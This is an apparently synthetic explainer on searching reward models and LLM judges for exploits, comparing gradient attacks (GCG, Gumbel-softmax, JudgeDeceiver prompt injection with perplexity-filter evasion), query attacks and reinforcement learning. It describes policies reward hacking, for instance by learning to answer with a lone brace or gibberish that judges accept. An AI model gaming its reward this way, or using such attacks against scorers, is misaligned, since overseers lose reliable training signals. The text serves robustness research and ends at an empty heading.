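# How gradient attacks, query attacks and reinforcement learning search reward models for exploits

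## Reward models, judges and three ways to search them for errors

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for the quality of the response. Companies use reward models to train large language models. The model in training writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback because the scores came from a model of human preferences. It is now also used for subjects such as mathematics, where a second language model often grades the answers.

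All of these scorers give high scores to some bad answers, so training a model to score well also pushes it towards those answers. There are three ways to search for these errors. A gradient attack uses the scorer's internals to work out which changes to a text would raise its score. A query attack submits texts and uses only the scores that come back. Reinforcement learning also acts as a search, even if nobody intends it to, because the model in training tries different answers and learns to repeat the kinds that score well. Researchers can run the first two before training starts, but they disagree about whether the results predict what training will find. This disagreement is mostly implicit in which kind of attacker they choose to study.

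### The scorers

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe for a reward model. Take a language model and attach a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single number. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human judgement of which is better. Then adjust the weights so that the better one tends to score higher. The training treats the gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, as a prediction of which response a person would choose:

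P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) scored texts with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2. Answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48, while strings of random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write) averaged −3.42.

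An LLM judge is a language model that grades responses by writing a verdict. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which the judge receives a question, a reference answer and the response to be marked, then outputs YES or NO. The training code turns YES into a reward of 1 and NO into 0. Judges are useful where a correct answer can take too many forms for a fixed rule to recognise.

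A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, while an ordinary reward model scores only the whole. The best way to combine the step scores into one depends on what the model learned to predict. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) uses the last step's score for the Skywork process reward models, which estimate the chance of eventual success, and the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is trained to detect the first error.

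### An exploit, and what training does with it

An exploit is a bad response that the scorer rates as good. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a simple example by submitting a single opening brace, "{", as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. One judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for checking answers, accepted it on 63% of them. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger and newer model, accepted it on 84.7%, even though it was instructed to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. These percentages are false-positive rates, which measure how often a judge accepts a given wrong response. They vary widely between judges, with no obvious pattern. Qwen3.8-27B, a close relative of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, never accepted the brace.

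Whether a flaw like this does any harm in training depends on how the scores reach the model's weights. The model in training is the policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, and it means a probability distribution: given a prompt, the policy assigns some probability to every possible response, and writing an answer amounts to drawing one at random. Most of the experiments on judges use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this:

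1. Pick a prompt and let the policy write a group of responses to it, say eight.
2. Have the scorer score each one.
3. Subtract the group's average from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those in responses with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits how much one step can change.

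Suppose the prompt is a hard problem and seven of the eight responses are honest attempts that end in a wrong number. The judge gives each of these 0, but gives 1 to the eighth response, which is just "{". The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the brace has an advantage of about +2.47 and each honest attempt has −0.35. The update makes the brace more likely and the reasoning in the honest attempts less likely, on this prompt and to some extent on others, so the policy may produce the brace twice at the next step.

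How strongly GRPO reinforces the brace depends on how many responses the judge accepts and on whether the policy samples a brace at all. If the problem is easier, so that five of the honest attempts are right and the judge accepts six responses in all, the advantage of the brace falls to 0.54. (For a group of eight, the general formula, which Lyu and colleagues use, is √(7(1−q)/(8q)), where q is the share of responses accepted.) If the judge accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) points out. If none of the eight responses is a brace, the judge's tendency to accept braces remains but has no effect on the update.

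### Three searchers

An attacker who has the scorer's weights has white-box access and can compute gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each part of the input changes. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the scores has black-box access. A laboratory usually has white-box access to its own reward model, and anyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are published. Reinforcement learning is black-box whoever runs it, because an algorithm like GRPO uses only the scores.

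| Method | What it gets back | Which inputs it may try | What it changes | Does the result read as natural text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | The score and its gradient | Any string of tokens, often a short one added to a fixed response | The text | Rarely |
| Query attack | The score or verdict on inputs of its own choice | Anything the attacker can write or generate | The text | Sometimes |
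| Reinforcement learning | The scores of the policy's own samples | Only what the current policy happens to produce | The policy's weights | Usually |

The last column follows Tiwari and colleagues, who class gradient-optimised tokens as unnatural and the output of reinforcement learning as natural. The word "usually" is needed there because reinforcement learning sometimes produces unnatural text too. Zhao and colleagues first noticed their judge's weakness when a training run collapsed and the policy began to answer with only short English openers such as "Thought process:". But *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) records a mathematics run in which, by step 167, the policy was producing "illardAuthProviderAuthProviderPointerException". The judge passed this string although the correct answer was 120, and from step 169 onwards it passed empty responses too.

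The methods differ in what they change. Gradient and query attacks produce a text, which someone can inspect and then add to the scorer's training data as a bad example. Reinforcement learning trains a model that keeps producing the exploit.

### What makes one search stronger than another

A search is powerful to the extent that it gets high scores for bad responses within a given budget. A search that gets a reward model to overrate a correct but wordy answer by half a point has found only a minor error. Budgets are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Tiwari and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of gradient optimisation on eight flawed solutions, while a single training run by Lyu and colleagues had a judge mark 76,800 responses, and it is not clear how many marked responses should count as equal to one round of optimisation.

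A search's power depends on how much information each trial returns and which inputs the search can propose. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and a score is one number, but a gradient contains many numbers. The scorer represents each token as a vector, so for a 100-token string and vectors of length 1,500, the gradient has 150,000 entries. Each entry estimates how the score would respond to a small change in one coordinate. Tokens cannot change by small amounts, so attacks on text use the entries to guess which tokens are worth swapping. In practice, a policy that writes fluent English can propose far fewer inputs than an attack that can put any token anywhere.

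Gradient attacks usually get more information from each trial and can also reach a wider range of text, so people tend to confuse the two advantages. Zhang and colleagues separated them. They trained an attacking language model with GRPO using only the reward model's scores, so each trial returned no more information than in ordinary training. But they also applied a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary, which replaced each token the attacker wrote with a different one before it reached the reward model. The attacker could therefore start from ordinary sentences while the reward model received gibberish. This is a query attack that uses reinforcement learning methods. The gibberish averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for the GPT-5 answers, and all 800 test responses outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. A second version, in which the scrambling came from a mismatch between two models'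 vocabularies, averaged +33.64.

A search can therefore reach very high scores on very bad text without a gradient, provided that it can propose such text. The scores also had to guide the search, since random tokens from the same huge space averaged −3.42. Other searches have a gradient but a limited set of inputs. For example, some developers train image generators by passing the reward's gradient back through the image into the generator's weights, which gives rich information, but only about images the generator can produce. So when a gradient attack finds something that training did not, the reason may be that the attack could try inputs the policy would never write, rather than that it used the gradient.

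### How far away is an exploit?

A language model gives every string at least a tiny probability, so "never" is imprecise. The size of that probability matters, and three related quantities measure it.

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. A token with probability one half has a log-probability of −0.69 nats. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Ten such tokens in a row have a total log-probability of −6.9 nats.

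Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. In a text with perplexity 2, each token is on average as hard to predict as a coin flip. Natural text has low perplexity under a good language model and gibberish has high perplexity, so perplexity is often used as a proxy for how natural a text reads.

KL divergence compares two distributions, usually the trained policy P and the starting policy Q. For every response it takes the logarithm of P's probability over Q's, then averages over the responses that P produces:

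KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

If the starting policy answers "{" one time in a thousand and the trained policy always does, the divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. Trainers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the policy from producing outputs on which the scorer is unreliable. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind. Zhang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues both left it out of their experiments.

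Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used a gradient attack to find 133-token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. Under Llama 2-chat, a chat model that might serve as the starting policy, the best string had a log-probability of −1339.7 nats, or about 10 nats per token (a perplexity of roughly 23,700). The probability of the whole string is around one in 10^582, so no training run will ever sample it from that model by chance.

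A policy that produced the string 1% of the time, and otherwise behaved exactly like Llama 2-chat, would have a KL divergence of only 13.35 nats from the original model, because the string's enormous log-ratio is weighted by just 1%. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the best one in about 630,000 of the chat model's ordinary responses, and Kwa and colleagues calculate that this would earn far more reward. The policy that uses the string is fairly close to the original model, but training that relies on sampling would have no realistic chance of finding it.

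## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Many researchers test scorers with gradient attacks, even though these mostly produce strings that may seem irrelevant to training because no training run will ever sample them. Researchers seldom defend this choice at length, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct and better than it first appears.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) write in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that in reinforcement learning from human feedback "the policy model itself acts as an adaptive adversary". This requires no intent, because each update adapts the policy to the scorer. Training can continue for hundreds or thousands of steps while the scorer's weights usually stay fixed. In computer security, this order puts the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender has to commit to a design before the attacker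 starts adapting to it.

Security researchers distrust tests that use only a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks (prompts that make a chat model comply with requests it should refuse) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model processes). In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues tested a commercial judge on Alibaba's PAI platform. The judge looked robust because conventional attacks failed, but its verdicts changed when the researchers added long suffixes to texts from PAIR, a method in which one language model keeps rewriting an attack in response to feedback.

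A laboratory may use today's scorer to train a future policy with an algorithm that nobody has published yet. If the scorer is safe only because current policies are bad at finding its flaws, it will stop being safe when policies get better at finding them. Testing with access to the scorer's weights and gradients leaves some margin for those stronger policies.

There is also a simple mathematical reason. The bad responses that a policy can produce are a subset of all bad responses, so for any prompt:

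highest score of a bad response the policy can produce ≤ highest score of any bad response

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy or the training algorithm, so a developer who could show that it is low would not need to predict what either will do. But nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a single response has about 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes. A gradient attack gives a lower bound, since the worst case is at least as bad as the worst string the attack found.

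### Greedy coordinate gradient, step by step

The standard gradient attack on text is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed it to jailbreak chat models, but the same search works on a reward model. The attacker takes a bad response, adds a suffix of arbitrary tokens and keeps changing the suffix to raise the score r. Each step of the search has six parts:

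1. **One-hot encoding.** Write each suffix token as a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's own place and 0 everywhere else. The scorer multiplies this list by its table of token vectors, so the score becomes an ordinary function of numbers that can vary smoothly.
2. **Gradient.** Run the scorer once forwards and once backwards. For each position i this gives a list g_i with one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
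3. **First-order estimate.** Replacing token a with token b turns one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1, so r(new) ≈ r(old) + g_i[b] − g_i[a].
4. **Shortlist.** At each position, keep the k tokens with the highest entries in g_i. The term g_i[a] is the same for every replacement at that position and cannot affect their order.
5. **Exact re-scoring.** Make a batch of candidate suffixes. Each one differs from the current suffix at one randomly chosen position, where it has a random token from that position's shortlist. Run the scorer on all of them.
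6. **Greedy update.** Adopt the candidate with the highest true score and start again.

The fifth part is necessary because the third part's estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a whole token is a large change.

A toy scorer makes this concrete. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, "ant", "bee", "cat" and "dog", and each token's vector is a single number: 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The suffix has two tokens with values u and v, and the bad response with its suffix scores

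r = −1 + 3u − u² + v + uv

The search starts from "ant ant", where u = v = 0 and the score is −1. The slope of r is 3 − 2u + v = 3 in the first position and 1 + u = 1 in the second. Multiplying each slope by the tokens' values gives the one-hot gradients, which are (0, 3, 6, 9) for the first position and (0, 1, 2, 3) for the second. With a shortlist of two tokens per position, there are four candidates to re-score:

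| Candidate | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| cat ant | 5 | 1 |
| dog ant | 8 | −1 |
| ant cat | 1 | 1 |
| ant dog | 2 | 2 |

The suffix "dog ant" has the highest gradient estimate but scores no better than the starting point, because the −u² term cancels the whole gain. GCG adopts "ant dog", which scores 2. At the next step, the slope in the first position rises to 6, because the uv term makes a high first value more useful when the second is high. The estimates for "cat dog" and "dog dog" are now 14 and 20, and their true scores are 10 and 11. GCG adopts "dog dog", the best of all 16 possible suffixes, even though putting "dog" first gave no gain one step earlier.

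Zou and colleagues ran their attack for 500 steps on a 20-token suffix. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, each step has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. The attack shortlists 256 tokens per position, which leaves 5,120 swaps, and evaluates 512 of them exactly. A full run therefore makes 256,000 exact evaluations to optimize one suffix. In the training runs of Lyu and colleagues, the judge marked less than a third as many responses, spread over many problems.

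Small changes to the search can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. AutoPrompt, an older method, uses the gradient to pick replacements, as GCG does, but at each step it chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same budget and had them search for inputs that would make a chat model output an exact harmful string. On Vicuna-7B, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%.

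### Relaxing tokens into probabilities

Another way round the problem of discrete tokens is to let the suffix be a blend. Each position gets a set of adjustable numbers θ, one per token, and a formula turns these into probabilities:

p_b = exp((θ_b + n_b)/τ) / Σ_c exp((θ_c + n_c)/τ)

The scorer then receives the average of all the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities. The score now changes smoothly with θ, so the attacker can adjust θ by ordinary gradient steps, with no shortlist or swapping. The terms n are random noise from the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method, Gumbel-softmax, its name. With this noise, picking the token with the largest θ + n is equivalent to drawing a token at random from the probabilities that θ alone would give. The temperature τ controls how much the average blends different tokens. As τ approaches zero, nearly all of the probability goes to one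 token.

The attack can fail when the attacker turns the blend back into text. In the toy example, with "ant" in the second position, an equal blend of "ant" and "dog" in the first has the value 1.5 and scores 1.25. Both "ant" and "dog" score −1 there, and no real token scores more than 1, so no text can achieve the blend's score. For this reason, Tiwari and colleagues added an entropy term to their objective to push their optimised vectors towards real tokens.

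Zou and colleagues also tried GBDA, an attack that uses Gumbel-softmax, on their exact-string task. It failed on every string for both models. An evaluator using only GBDA would have missed a weakness that GCG exposed in most cases with the same suffix length and number of steps. This is good evidence that a scorer's safety should not depend on the limits of current optimisers, although the models tested were chat models rather than scorers.

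### What the attack tries to raise

GCG works by improving a number, and the right number to use depends on the scorer. For a reward model, it is the score itself, which reflects even tiny gains. Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful when the altered version of a rejected response scores higher than the preferred response to the same prompt.

A yes-or-no judge returns only a verdict, but an attacker with the weights can see what lies behind it. Before a language model picks its next token, it computes a number called a logit for each possible token, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely. *AdvJudge-Zero* writes the verdict as a gap between two logits:

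F = z_No − z_Yes

The verdict is "Yes" when F is below zero, so the attack pushes F down. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + e^F). Suppose a swap lowers F from 4 to 3.5. The probability of "Yes" rises from 1.8% to 2.9%, but the verdict is still "No", so training code that uses only the verdict would give a reward of 0 both before and after the swap. The gradient attacker knows that the swap helped and can build on it. For judges that give a mark on a scale, Li and colleagues define the attacker's goal as maximizing the probability of the top mark.

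A pairwise judge sees two responses and names the better one. Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025), in *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, attach a suffix to response B and maximise

P(judge picks B) − P(judge picks A)

An attacker can manipulate a pairwise comparison, but this is harder than raising an absolute score, because the result also depends on the other response, which the attacker may not have seen, and on the order in which the judge reads the two. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) recommends pairwise comparison over absolute scoring as a defence for LLM judges, even though it requires more computation.

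### Gradient attacks on judges

The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes JudgeDeceiver as the first optimisation-based prompt injection attack on LLM judges. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who has the judge's weights and knows the question, the judge's prompt and the response to promote, but does not know the competing responses or the order of presentation.

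To make up for the missing information, they had GPT-3.5 write stand-ins for the competing responses, which they call shadow responses. They then optimised a 20-token suffix for up to 600 steps with a GCG-style search. The loss was a weighted sum of three terms:

L = α · L_sentence + β · L_option + λ · L_perplexity

The first term is the negative log-probability that the judge writes a complete verdict in favour of the promoted response. The second is the negative log-probability of only the token that names the winning option, which focuses the search on the token that decides the verdict. The third is the perplexity of the suffix, which the attack kept low to get past perplexity filters. At every step the attack added up the losses with the promoted response in each possible position. It moved on to a new set of shadow responses only when the suffix worked in all positions against the current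 set.

JudgeDeceiver was tested on 20 hand-picked questions, with 50 competing responses to each. The judges were Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5, two small open models of the time. The attacked response won 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Plain GCG won about 40% of the time against Mistral-7B and 30% against OpenChat-3.5, and a handwritten sentence of praise won about 20% and 10%. JudgeDeceiver's success also depended less on the order of the responses. The judge chose the attacked response in both orders in 79% to 87% of cases. On one benchmark, plain GCG won 38% of the time against Mistral-7B but only 8.6% in both orders.

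Much of the attack's strength comes from details unrelated to the judge. On a single question with Mistral-7B, the full method succeeded 97% of the time when the search started from repetitions of the word "correct", 81% when it started from a handwritten sentence and 70% when it started from exclamation marks. Dropping the perplexity term, which favors more natural text, raised success by only one point in that test. The number of shadow responses also mattered. An attack using four succeeded at least 98% of the time when the judge compared up to four candidates, but only 79% when it compared five.

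Maloyan and colleagues attacked two 3-billion-parameter judges, Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B. Using GCG to optimize the difference between P(B) and P(A) reversed 31.2% and 32.4% of their verdicts, respectively. A less direct objective rewarded suffixes that made the judge's written justification more positive, with words such as "accurate" and without words such as "incorrect". It reversed 15.2% and 16.7%. Random text of the same length reversed 1.2% and 1.5%, and shuffling the tokens of successful suffixes reduced the rate to 2.8% and 3.1%, so the effect depended on the specific tokens and their order. They did not test the responses in reverse order, where plain GCG did so badly in the earlier experiments.

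Maloyan and colleagues also report success rates for JudgeDeceiver on the same two judges, 22.8% and 24.1%, far below the figures of Shi and colleagues. The two studies used different judges and possibly different versions of the attack. Maloyan and colleagues describe JudgeDeceiver as a set of universal templates that need no optimisation for the particular case, whereas Shi and colleagues optimised a separate suffix for each question. An attack success rate applies only to a particular judge and implementation, so neither 23% nor 93% measures how bad the worst case is.

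### How much a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that an exploit exists, but a failed one may mean either that the scorer is robust or that the search was poor, and it is often hard to tell which. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG jailbreaks on three chat models. With GPT-4o judging what counted as harmful, the attack succeeded 62.6% of the time on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on one with 20 billion. Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to a landscape that is harder to search, where a greedy method gets stuck at points where no single swap helps. The three models come from different families, however, so size may not be the only cause. The attack also tested only 100 candidates in each of 200 rounds, about 8% of the evaluations in the original recipe.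 Tamber and colleagues warn that small attack budgets can make scorers look more robust than they are.

The attacks also keep improving. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's backward pass with a prediction of the gradient that takes less compute, and gets 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks in the same time, in settings where the attack works at all. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) moved the optimised tokens from the end of the prompt to the beginning. Success rose from 45% to 60% on Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 94% to 71% on Mistral-7B, so a thorough evaluator would have to try both positions. *SlotGCG* first looks for the most vulnerable places to insert tokens and reports success rates 14% higher than those of GCG-based attacks. All three studies concern jailbreaks, but the improvements don't seem specific to chat models.

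All of this supports testing against the strongest attacker, but it also limits what the test can establish. If better optimisers keep appearing, a scorer that resists today's GCG may not resist next year's version. The test gives the developer a lower bound on the damage, but the guarantee in the inequality requires an upper bound.

### Predictions for training

If the gradient attack is the right standard, a scorer it can exploit should be unsafe to train on, and one that withstands it should be safer.

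The inequality supports only the second of these, and only to the extent that the attack comes close to the true worst case. A scorer could fail badly on strings that no policy ever writes, like the ones Kwa and colleagues found, and still be harmless in training. Concluding that a scorer's exploits will harm training requires the further premise that different flaws have common causes, which is plausible. A reward model that gives gibberish a high score has not tied its score firmly to quality, and it would be a little surprising if that affected only gibberish. If the premise is right, a gradient attack is a quick way to detect a general weakness, even when the strings it finds are irrelevant.

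The premise also implies that repairing what attacks find should make training safer, and there is some evidence that it does. Tamber and colleagues report less reward hacking (a policy raising its score without getting better) when they train policies against reward models hardened with adversarial examples. However, they combined gradient-guided token swaps with cruder edits and inserted sentences, so their result doesn't show that gradients in particular helped. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports finding adversarial responses, for use as training data, against three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The vulnerabilities differed between models, and attacks on one of the two Nemotron models did not work on the other, so developers cannot assume that test results for one reward model hold for another.

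The prediction is most interesting where a gradient attack and a simpler test disagree, as they do in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026). Gao tested four judges that decide whether a chat model's response is harmful. Three were general language models with a grading prompt, and the fourth was a 13-billion-parameter classifier that its developers had fine-tuned for this task. If a developer rewarded a policy for responses that such a judge labels harmless, a harmful response with that label would be an exploit.

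Gao first wrapped the unchanged harmful text in ordinary English, such as an opening refusal or a claim that the text was dialogue from a novel. For the three general models, at least one of four wrappers changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, though two of these figures are based on only 16 and 47 cases. For the classifier, the figure was 3.4%. A search through a larger set of wrappers, guided by the classifier's probabilities, got only 1 of 15 responses past it.

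Gao then ran GCG on the classifier, with a 20-token suffix and the logit gap as the objective. The attack changed 21 of 30 verdicts, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 86%. Each attack used at most 50 steps of 32 candidates, or 1,600 evaluations, which is well under 1% of the usual budget. The successful attacks needed 21 steps on average. In the other nine cases, the search barely moved the classifier, which still gave a probability of at least 93% that the response was harmful. Gao expects a larger budget would change more of the nine verdicts and treats 70% as a lower bound.

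This classifier is unsafe to train on if judged by the strongest attacker, although it is by far the safest of the four against text that a fluent writer of English could produce. Gao did not train a policy against any of the four classifiers.

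## The case that training finds only what the policy samples

Many researchers who study reward hacking think reward models shouldn't be judged by the strongest attacker. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only what the policy writes, so they think a flaw matters only if the policy is likely to write something that triggers it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu object that gradient attacks produce strings "that a real RL policy would never sample". Someone who holds this view would probably be willing to train a policy against Gao's classifier, which often failed against the gradient attack GCG but rarely against ordinary English.

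### What an update can contain

The argument rests on how the policy's weights change. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y to some prompt, and r(y) the score of that response. Training tries to raise the average score:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

The weights affect π but not r, so the gradient of J with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

This sum runs over every possible response, which makes it impossible to compute. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), by the ordinary rule for differentiating a logarithm, and this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own responses:

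∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

Subtracting a constant from every score leaves the result unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and so their gradients add up to zero. If the constant is the average score, what remains of r(y) is the advantage A(y):

∇J = E[ A(y) ∇log π(y) ]

A training step estimates this average from N sampled responses:

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ A(yᵢ) ∇log π(yᵢ)

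Each term in the policy-gradient estimate comes from a response in the batch. An exploit outside the batch therefore doesn't affect the update, whether the reward model would have scored it 1 or a million. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards and caps the size of the policy change, but neither step adds responses that the policy did not sample.

The exact gradient contains a term for the exploit, weighted by its probability. Sampling estimates this term correctly on average, but if the probability is one in a billion, the estimate is zero in almost every step and produces a full-sized update in the rare batch that includes the exploit.

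Meanwhile, training reinforces other responses. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse an idealised policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response. When the sampled batch earns a positive reward overall, the update lowers the numbers of all the responses outside it. Their concern is that training may lose rare correct answers this way, but a judge that accepts an exploit treats it just like a correct answer, so the same analysis applies. Suppose the policy has a probability μ of writing something the judge accepts and a probability τ of writing the exploit in particular. A group of N responses then gives the policy something to learn from, but misses the exploit, with probability

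(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

For a group of eight, with μ at 50% and τ at 1%, this is 91.6%.

### The wait for a first sample

If the policy has a fixed probability p of writing an exploit in each response, it takes 1/p responses on average to produce its first exploit. The chance of at least one exploit in n responses is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table compares a run of 8,000 responses, as in Li, Wu and Liu, with one of 76,800, as in Lyu and colleagues.

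| Propensity | Expected wait, in responses | In steps of 16 responses | Chance within 8,000 | Chance within 76,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 6 | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 625 | 55% | >99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 6,250 | 7.7% | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 62,500 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 62.5 million | 0.0008% | 0.008% |

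The shorter run will almost certainly find an exploit with a propensity of one in a thousand, but it is very unlikely to find one with a propensity of one in a million. A run ten times longer has the same chance of finding an exploit that is only ten times rarer, which makes little difference for a string like the one Kwa and colleagues found.

Some evidence supports this. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They took up to 16,384 samples per question and counted a question as within reach if at least one sample was correct. Training brought 48 new questions within reach of one model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, and put 175 out of reach, while 2,388 stayed within reach. Much of the improvement came from producing already reachable answers more reliably. On a hard graph-colouring task,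 an earlier version of the model succeeded on the first attempt 96% of the time, up from 12% before training, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved every problem. Exploits may be easier to find than these solutions, since a policy can sample a single brace more easily than a long chain of correct reasoning.

### Exploits that become more likely before anyone sees them

The table assumes that the propensity stays fixed, but a real policy doesn't have a separate number for each response. All its responses depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one changes the probabilities of others. For a small step of size η on a sampled response y, the log-probability of an unseen exploit e changes by roughly

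Δ log π(e) ≈ η A(y) · ⟨∇log π(e), ∇log π(y)⟩

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large and positive when the same changes to the weights make both responses more likely. For example, reinforcing one very short answer will probably make other very short answers more likely too. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and each training step adds 0.1 nats to its log-probability. After 69 steps its probability is one in a thousand, and the expected number of responses needed to sample it has fallen from a million to a thousand, even though the policy has not yet produced it.

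An exploit's own score has no effect on training until the policy samples it, but reinforcing similar responses that score well can make the policy more likely to sample the exploit. Training is less likely to find a string of random-looking tokens this way, because a fluent policy would write few similar responses to reinforce.

Wu and colleagues measured the probability their models assigned to correct reasoning written by stronger models, and found that training raised it on some questions and lowered it on others. On olympiad questions that only the trained model solved, training reduced the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning from 1.65 to 1.38, meaning the model assigned it a higher probability. On AIME 2024 competition questions that neither the original nor the trained model solved, training raised the perplexity from 8.76 to 14.91.

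### The best policy and the one that training reaches

Theoretical arguments about reward hacking often describe the policy that training would produce if it succeeded completely. With a KL penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution:

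π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula expresses each score as r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best possible policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. A perfect gradient attack would find the same response.

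With a yes-or-no judge and β set to 0.05, accepting a response multiplies its weight by e^20, or about 485 million. If the judge accepts an exploit that the starting policy writes one time in a billion, on a problem the policy otherwise never solves, the exploit ends up with a weight of 0.485 against 1 for everything else. The best policy then writes it 33% of the time. If the starting policy already solves the problem 20% of the time, the correct answers get the same multiplier, and the exploit's probability rises to only about five in a billion.

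In the unsolved case, the best policy uses the exploit a third of the time, but a run that samples 76,800 responses from the starting policy has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it. The formula takes every string into account, including those a run never samples and so cannot learn from.

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this gap with a coverage coefficient, the largest value of π*(y)/π₀(y) over all responses y. This is roughly the number of responses one has to draw from the starting policy to get a high reward by chance, about 330 million in the example. They prove, for a simplified class of policies, that any algorithm that gets its responses by sampling from the model needs at least about this many draws in the worst case, or e^(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the maximum reward. Algorithms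 that explore deliberately can reduce the number of responses that need scoring, but the same lower bound still applies to the number they generate.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach it. Gradient attacks test whether the target is bad. The sampling argument allows for a bad target but depends on training falling short of it. Kwa and colleagues likewise write that the outcome depends on training dynamics, because the objective alone does not determine which high-scoring policy a run will reach.

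Even the best policy would sometimes leave an exploit unused. The top string that Kwa and colleagues found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary responses. The string had a log-probability of −1,340 nats, so its lead of 1.9 points would make up for that only if β were below about 0.0014.

### Turner's argument against robust grading

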